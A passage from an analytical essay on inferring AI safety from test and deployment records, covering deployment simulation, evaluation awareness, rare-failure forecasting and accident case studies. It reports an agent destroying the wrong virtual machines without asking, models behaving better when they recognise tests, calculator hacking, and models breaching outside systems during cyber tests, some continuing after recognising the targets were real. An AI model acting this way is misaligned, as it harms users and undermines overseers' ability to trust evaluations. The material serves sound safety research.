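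The same system card reports a forecast that seems to have come true. In simulated coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when employees used the model for real work. In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those without asking. OpenAI says such behaviour remains rare.

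### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with older ChatGPT models. Researchers gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to share what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

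Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. A new model can evidently show new faults even in response to old requests, since the WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

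WildChat works much less well for behaviours that involve tools or long tasks. In Sheahan and Carroll's wider study of five models, errors for the six behaviours most connected to such work were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's written reasoning, but in the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the conduct behaviours only from 2.5 to 3.1.

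Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found something wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that both studies covered, the order was almost the same as in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. Both methods may be detecting a general difference in safety, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that they may instead be detecting common faults such as overconfidence, and thus reveal little about rare and serious ones. They also worry that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its own developer. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

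### A method tested by its developer

OpenAI built the models, chose the behaviours, wrote the graders and holds the conversations. Registering the forecasts in advance reduces its room to make choices that flatter the results, and it published enough figures for outsiders to see that predicting no change did about as well on GPT-5.4. But nobody outside the company can regrade the conversations or check whether the excluded ones would have changed the result. An independent test with WildChat would still need a developer to supply the real rates of the behaviours for comparison.

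Repeated forecasts could make up for some of this, but OpenAI could not fairly check the next ones. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, it described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. By July it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. A new release creates the same difficulty for the robot's record, but here the developer changed the method of measurement as well as the model.

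The GPT-5.6 card forecasts that replies concealing uncertainty will fall by 10% and false claims of completed work by about 30%. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of a 10% change makes sense only if the same error affects both models and cancels out. OpenAI also tested many behaviours at the 10% significance level without correcting for how many it tested, which will produce some false alarms.

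### Models that recognise tests

Models have trouble telling replayed conversations from real use, which gives these conversations another advantage over written tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 throughout. They showed a separate copy of the model a full transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends). They also counted metagaming, or any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want to see.

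| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
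| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The model recognised between 98.9% and 100% of each kind of traditional test, usually from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, mostly when people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It judged almost the same share of simulated conversations to be tests.

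The first column measures whether the model could recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked, and the values in the other two columns are usually far lower. Recognition is probably harmless in a mathematics contest, since knowing that a problem comes from an exam doesn't make it easier to solve. Recognition matters most for behaviour the model can adjust, such as deceiving users or breaking rules.

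The simulated deployment result comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues its predecessor's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested affects a test record only if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness has already influenced alignment test results, and cite work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Williams and colleagues had models read GPT-5.2's reasoning and judge whether awareness had affected its behaviour. It seemed to do so more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. These judgements are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only whether the model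 thinks it is being tested.

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and its collaborators trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. The fall may mean that the models scheme less overall, or partly that they scheme less when they think they are being tested, and we can't tell which from the test scores alone.

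How much to discount a test record depends on whether a model behaves differently only when it mentions being tested, or also when it recognises a test silently. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming tests. If it behaved perfectly in those and as usual in the rest, the failure rate in the rest would be 1/(1 − 0.268), or about 1.4, times the measured rate, which an assessor could easily allow for. But if silent recognition is enough to change behaviour, very few of the tests would be informative. The model could recognise 99.99% of them when asked, so only about one in 10,000 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect anything.

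In that case, a longer record doesn't help. If a model passes 3,000 recognisable tests without a failure, the classical bound limits its failure rate to about one per 1,000, but only in conversations that look like tests, which make up about one in 19 real conversations. The tests put no limit on failures in the other 18, just as the robot's old record put none on failures in front of glass partitions. Ordinary mistakes probably occur at similar rates in both kinds of conversation, so such a record still supports claims about competence better than claims about honesty.

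An assessor can log whether a separate model recognised each run as a test, then count the clean runs that remain after excluding the recognised ones. Testers can also try to write more realistic tests. The researcher Igor Ivanov says he has built scheming tests that models could not distinguish from real use, though he is reporting on his own tests.

The problem may be worse with newer models. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, doubted how much its own tests of Astra could show. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits its alignment results and that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

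Harder-to-read reasoning would also affect deployment simulation, because its graders rely on that reasoning to detect misconduct such as fabricated facts. If a new model fabricates facts as often as the old one but no longer mentions it in its reasoning, the graders will find fewer cases both in the simulation and after release. The forecast would then look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates were both too low.

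## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of turning up in a test of a million. In a billion conversations, it will happen about 100 times. Deployment simulation, as Williams and colleagues used it, can't detect failures this rare. A developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to claim a rate below one in 10 million using the zero-failure bound. Estimating a rate takes even more data than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes 10 million runs to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%.

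Researchers have tried to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in tests by measuring how close a system comes to failing, or by making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for the increase.

### Scoring near misses

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a query that gets a safe reply today may get a harmful one tomorrow. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. A query that goes wrong once in 100 replies and one that goes wrong once in a billion will both probably pass a single test, despite their very different elicitation probabilities.

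They forecast three quantities for a system that will receive n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad reply if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

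All three depend mostly on a few very risky queries, which a small test will probably miss. The method therefore looks at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the test grows. It first converts each elicitation probability, p, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

and fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

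Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and exp(−exp(−Q(n))) converts it back into a probability. (The paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round in this last step.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three standard distributions. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to follow it because of an analogy with how language models improve during training. This is a reason to try the method, but tests are needed to show whether it can be trusted.

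### A worked forecast

Suppose the hospital has a chatbot that must never tell patients to change a prescribed dose. Testers collect 999 questions and estimate how often the chatbot's reply to each one breaks this rule. The ten highest probabilities are 1%, 0.4%, 0.25%, 0.15%, 0.1%, 0.07%, 0.06%, 0.045%, 0.035% and 0.025%, and the rest are negligible. If the testers had taken one reply per question, they would have had a 2% chance of seeing the failure.

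The highest score gets a survival share of 1/1,000, the next 2/1,000, and so on. The fitted line has a = −3.99 and b = −12.99.

| Questions in use | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | about 40% |
| 100,000 | 23% | about 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 44% | almost certain |

The riskiest of 100,000 questions would lead to bad advice about a quarter of the time. On average, the 100,000 questions would produce nearly five bad replies, about three quarters of them to questions at least as risky as the worst one in the test. The line also gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of questions that would lead to bad advice more than half the time. It is about one in 1.9 million.

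These forecasts are sensitive to a single score. If the riskiest test question had a probability of 2% instead of 1%, the worst-query risk for 100,000 questions would be 37%. If that question's probability were 0.5%, the forecast would be 16%.

Estimating the inputs also takes many replies. If the probability of a bad reply to a question is 0.025%, the testers need about 40,000 replies to that question to base the estimate on even ten bad ones. Doing the same for all 999 questions would take about 40 million. They could avoid most of this sampling by dropping questions that are clearly not among the riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

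### How accurate the forecasts were

In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues avoided this work by calculating the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The sentences contained information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. They compared the straight line with a log-normal fit, which fits one bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest.

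For worst-query risk, the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit was too low in 72%. The paper gives the average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | about 50 | about 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | about 6 | about 4,500 |
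| Aggregate risk | about 20 | about 330 |

An average error of a factor of 50 seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. These errors would rarely change a decision because most of the probabilities were so small, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Testing with 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the average error in worst-query risk from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

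A model can reveal the same information in many different wordings, so the probability of one sentence is a poor measure of danger. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller but more relevant test, in which they sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term in each reply. The forecasts of worst-query risk were decent but not impressive. They were off by 0.17 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the risk would exceed 50%.

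The other behaviours were misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no instructions in the small test had pushed the model past 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18. Choosing a bad answer to a multiple-choice question is also weak evidence that a model would act that way.

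Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing adversarial queries on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Few of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and none by more than 5,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale as a factor of 1,000, and the line would have to stay straight over that whole distance.

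### When the line misleads

Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same source, so their results don't cover cases where users' requests differ from testers'. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested such a case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using a model that had to keep a password secret. They made forecasts from the mildest kind of attempt to extract the password and checked them against other kinds. The squared error was about 4.5 times as large as when both sets had the same mix of attempts, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

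An assessor who can put an upper bound on the difference between test and use can partly allow for it. If questions at each high level of risk are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis supports making the forecast for ten times as many questions. The hospital would then use the 44% figure for 100,000 questions instead of 23%. This figure is not a guaranteed upper limit, because the fitted line is still uncertain.

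A test can also miss a rare kind of question by chance. Suppose one question in 5,000 includes a photographed label that the hospital's chatbot misreads, and the chatbot then gives bad dose advice 60% of the time. A test of 999 questions has an 82% chance of containing no such question, and the scores on the other questions would not reveal the problem. Among 100,000 questions, about 20 would include such a label, causing about 12 bad replies on top of the five in the forecast.

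Even with a representative test, the tail may bend, which makes the forecast too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that a line through ten points tends to be slightly too high even when the tail is straight, because the highest test scores are usually rarer than their assigned positions imply. That may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

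Schwarzer and Niekum found much worse underestimates on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. Using eleven models of between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Every model's forecast was too low for some number of queries. At each model's worst query count, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no consistent trend by model size.

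That result is less damning than it sounds because each forecast used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the test, too large a share to count as a tail. In a separate analysis of a similar score for one of these models, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Several other scores also gave forecasts that were too high, apparently because those scores had a ceiling. The direction of the error depends on the behaviour, the model and the size of the test, so an assessor can't correct it with a standard safety margin.

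Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its tail fits the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. In one version without their usual safeguards, however, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. In another, the forecasts became accurate, but the models mostly replied with asterisks.

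The method also assumes that users do not adapt. A patient who asks the riskiest question in the hospital's test once has a 1% chance of getting bad advice, but one who asks it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting bad advice at least once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of persistence on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them.

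Rewording a request can help an attacker even more. For one request, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A forecast based on randomly drawn queries will underestimate the risk from people who keep rewording a request until one version works.

### Oversampling dangerous situations

A tester who already knows which situations are dangerous can include more of them in the test and correct for the oversampling afterwards. In stratified sampling, the tester divides situations into groups, tests each group separately and weights its failure rate by its share of real use. Researchers studied rare failures in autonomous driving before language models, and Jones and colleagues cite 2018 work by Uesato and others.

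Suppose a child runs into the road on one car trip in 1,000. The car hits the child on 1% of those trips and crashes on one in a million of the others. If engineers simulated 100,000 random trips, they would see about 100 trips with a child and one crash. If they instead simulated 50,000 trips with a child and 50,000 without, they would see about 500 crashes on the trips with a child. Multiplying the 1% crash rate on those trips by their real frequency of 1/1,000 gives one crash per 100,000 trips, accurate to within about 10%.

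The other 50,000 trips will probably contain no crashes, in which case the zero-failure bound on their crash rate is six per 100,000. This is six times the risk the engineers measured precisely. Oversampling measures an anticipated hazard well but leaves less effort for finding others. The estimate also depends on the figure of one trip in 1,000, which has to come from records of real roads.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to each case instead of to whole groups. If situation z has probability P(z) in real use and Q(z) in the test, and f(z) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from N tests is

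(1/N) × the sum of f(z)·P(z)/Q(z)

A trip with a child has a probability of 0.001 on the road and 0.5 in the test, so each crash counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. The 500 crashes then count as one crash in 100,000 trips, as before.

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. Failures clustered strongly, and in one problem 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers start with random variants, identify which values appear in the failures and sample those values more often in the next round. They keep between 10% and 50% of the sampling random so that no failure has a weight above ten in the estimate.

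In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for equally precise results. Usually the savings ranged from none to a factor of 17, and they were smallest where failures were spread out. Despite the paper's title, its estimates were mostly for failure rates of around one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and it left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. It also assumes that every variant is equally likely, which would not be true for any real group of users.

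*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure through steps of increasing severity. If the failure is an extremely long reply, the tester keeps the 10% of prompts with the longest replies, creates variations whose replies are at least as long as the shortest of those, and repeats. If 30% of the prompts cause the failure after three such steps, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or three in 10,000. The method only requires the ability to query the model. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution over word fragments, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use.

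### Oversampling bad replies

With a language model, a tester can also hold the query fixed and oversample bad replies. Angell and colleagues altered a copy of the model to misbehave more often, sampled its replies, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original was to write it. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as a thousandth of a reply. A language model assigns an exact probability to every reply, so these weights don't depend on estimates from the outside world, as the weights for car trips do.

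The results generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The paper also reports much smaller probabilities, down to five in a trillion, but the method was checked against only 10,000 ordinary replies per query, too few to confirm figures that low. If the original model has a way of misbehaving that the altered copy hardly ever shows, the estimate will probably be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and concentrate more of the effort on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards the failure.

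Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing severe failures may itself be dangerous, which is a reason to prefer extrapolation. This concern matters little for a chatbot producing text in a closed test, but much more for an agent that can send messages or delete files.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls the two approaches complementary, since better elicitation probabilities should improve tail forecasts. Angell and colleagues tried the combination on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and almost every request in it also appeared in the first set in different words.

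If the same reduction held for the hospital's chatbot, its testers could use 2 to 4 million replies instead of 40 million. They would need the model's weights to make the altered copy, but a hospital that rents its chatbot from a supplier probably won't have them.

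## Case reports of records that did not predict what followed

After an accident, investigators can often work out which assumption behind a forecast was wrong. In each of the five cases below, people drew a mistaken conclusion from a record that looked reassuring.

### Challenger: near misses counted as successes

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a vehicle.

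NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, describes this disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. The 24 earlier flights without a loss were too few to show which estimate was right. The chance of such a record is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. The classical 95% upper bound on the risk after those flights is about one loss per 8.5 flights. Feynman preferred the much longer record of earlier rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs and 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

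Seals in the booster joints had shown damage on seven of the 24 flights, according to the commission's main report. Managers still counted those flights as evidence of safety because the shuttle had come back. Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. On one flight, gas had eroded a sealing ring by a third of its radius. A test ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a new bridge cracks under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights or could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

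The record even contained a warning about cold weather. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. The managers compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged seals and saw no clear pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch.

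### Therac-25: protection that hid a fault

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by AECL, a Canadian state-owned company. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

AECL reused some software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, in the Therac-25. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks, physical devices that shut off the beam if the settings were unsafe. According to Leveson's *Safeware*, AECL relied on the computer in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them.

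One remaining error appeared when an operator corrected a treatment setting very quickly. The screen showed the new setting, but part of the machine was still set up for the old one. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses from this error in 1986. Staff there had trouble reproducing the fault until they typed fast enough, as the machine's regular operator had learned to do with practice. The risk therefore grew as operators became faster, so a record from their first months would have understated it.

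*The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks limited the consequences. Leveson and Turner describe how the error came to light at a teaching centre in Chicago. Whenever new students started there, the Therac-20 blew fuses as often as three times a week, then ran for months without trouble. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the centre found that certain ways of editing the settings blew the fuses, and traced the blown fuses to the software error.

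An interlock can keep most of a machine's software failures out of its overdose record. Suppose the software sets up a dangerous beam in one treatment out of 10,000, and the interlock fails to stop it one time in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, patients receive an overdose once in 100 million treatments. Without the interlock, the same software would cause one overdose per 10,000 treatments. The overdose record measures only the product of the two rates. To learn the software's own rate, a hospital has to count how often the interlock acts, just as the robot's operator should log every time the bumper cuts the motor.

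AECL also trusted a repair too soon. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, but they blamed a faulty switch and modified the machine. The company then claimed that it had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but four of the six overdoses happened after that.

### Ariane 5: a good record on a different flight path

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion. The system's software came largely from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

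One part of that software aligned the system before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because Ariane 4 had once needed this to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the system shut down. The backup, which ran identical software, had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

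The engineers had identified seven numbers that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those numbers small enough. They were right about Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's requirements, so nobody working from those requirements had a reason to check the judgement again.

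The length of the Ariane 4 record was irrelevant because Ariane 4 never reached such high horizontal speeds as early in flight as Ariane 5 did. A ground test could have revealed the problem. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the actual flight. Before the launch, engineers had tested the whole rocket with a simulated version of the inertial reference system, partly because they considered the real one already qualified.

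In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, Le Lann (1996) disputes the Board's emphasis on software errors and blames the accident on a failure to work out what the new rocket and its environment required. On either account, someone needed to compare the old conditions with the new ones, which the proven-in-use rules for carrying over a record also require.

### Waymo: a rare situation in a large record

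By July 2025 Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 100 million miles, with far fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. On 20 August the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the change interacted badly with an older feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing and its stop arm was out.

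Waymo says this behaviour began with the new release, which would mean that earlier driving couldn't have revealed it. The company links 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the behaviour. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as two million miles a week, which comes to about 14.5 million miles over that period, or 1.2 million per citation. None of the incidents involved a collision, so they did not affect the crash rate. NHTSA made better use of the mileage when it opened its investigation in October. It knew of one incident from a media report, and reasoned that, given how far the fleet had driven, there had probably been others.

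Much of the evidence came from cameras on school buses. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Waymo's monitoring had also detected an early case in September, and its engineers identified the cause in October.

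Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company believed this made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix. By mid-January the school district had counted 24 violations, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

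That is five more violations in about eight weeks, compared with 1.5 a week before. If holidays took up three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The violations had therefore not stopped, but the count is not enough to establish whether the fix had reduced their rate.

One January case had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly on 12 January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests that "better than human drivers" is not a demanding standard here.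 Waymo had fixed one cause, but the district counted passed buses regardless of cause.

The matter is still open. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The rate did not necessarily rise, because the period after the fix was much longer than the one before and more people were watching for violations. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and violations lead to citations only if somebody records and reports them.

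The most useful missing figure is how many times Waymo's cars have met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for it in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the exact software version in each incident, but its November notice gives no total. Without that total, outsiders can't check the claim about human drivers.

### Anthropic: records that nobody had examined

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run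 the tests, had left a connection open. Both companies had assumed that nothing in the test environment could affect anyone outside it.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own stored runs, starting two days later. On the first day it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

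In some transcripts, the model recognized in writing that its target was real, which is unusually direct evidence. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Reading a small random sample would probably have missed the problem, because only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were involved. A 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 39% of the runs, or some 55,000. Searching every run for unexpected outside connections is far more practical. Anthropic also says that checking all internet access before the tests would have helped.

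These models mistook real systems for part of a test, the opposite of the usual concern about evaluation awareness. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer internal research model stopped once it found that its target was real. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautions that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish that they do.

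Anthropic has promised wider continuous monitoring of transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside vendors. It was also discussing a review in which METR, an independent evaluation organisation, would have access to all the transcripts. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also temporarily halted AI training and made organisational changes. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure in the models. That is plausible for a connection left open by mistake, but less plausible for the runs in which a model identified its target as real and continued.

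### Overlapping causes and the missing rate

Most of these cases have more than one cause.

| Case | Main cause | Contributing cause | Where people could have looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Near misses read as successes | Colder than any earlier launch | Seal damage and temperature on all 24 flights |
| Therac-25 | Hidden protection | Operators became faster | Blown fuses on the Therac-20 |
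| Ariane 5 | Changed conditions | A backup with the same fault | The planned flight path |
| Waymo | A rare situation | A new release, and a remote assistant's error | Bus cameras and a count of encounters |
| Anthropic | Records nobody examined | An open connection in a supposedly sealed test | Stored transcripts and network logs |

The last column relies on hindsight. Fuses can blow for many harmless reasons, and the Chicago physicist recognised the importance of the blown fuses only after hearing about the deaths in Tyler. An engineer would need to know how often similar warnings lead to nothing to judge how much attention one deserves, but accident reports don't cover the machines that blew fuses and never hurt anyone.

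The accounts also differ in quality. Official inquiries examined Challenger and Ariane 5 in detail. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and her account draws on publicly available documents. Two US agencies are still investigating the school bus incidents, and the account of Anthropic's tests comes from Anthropic itself.

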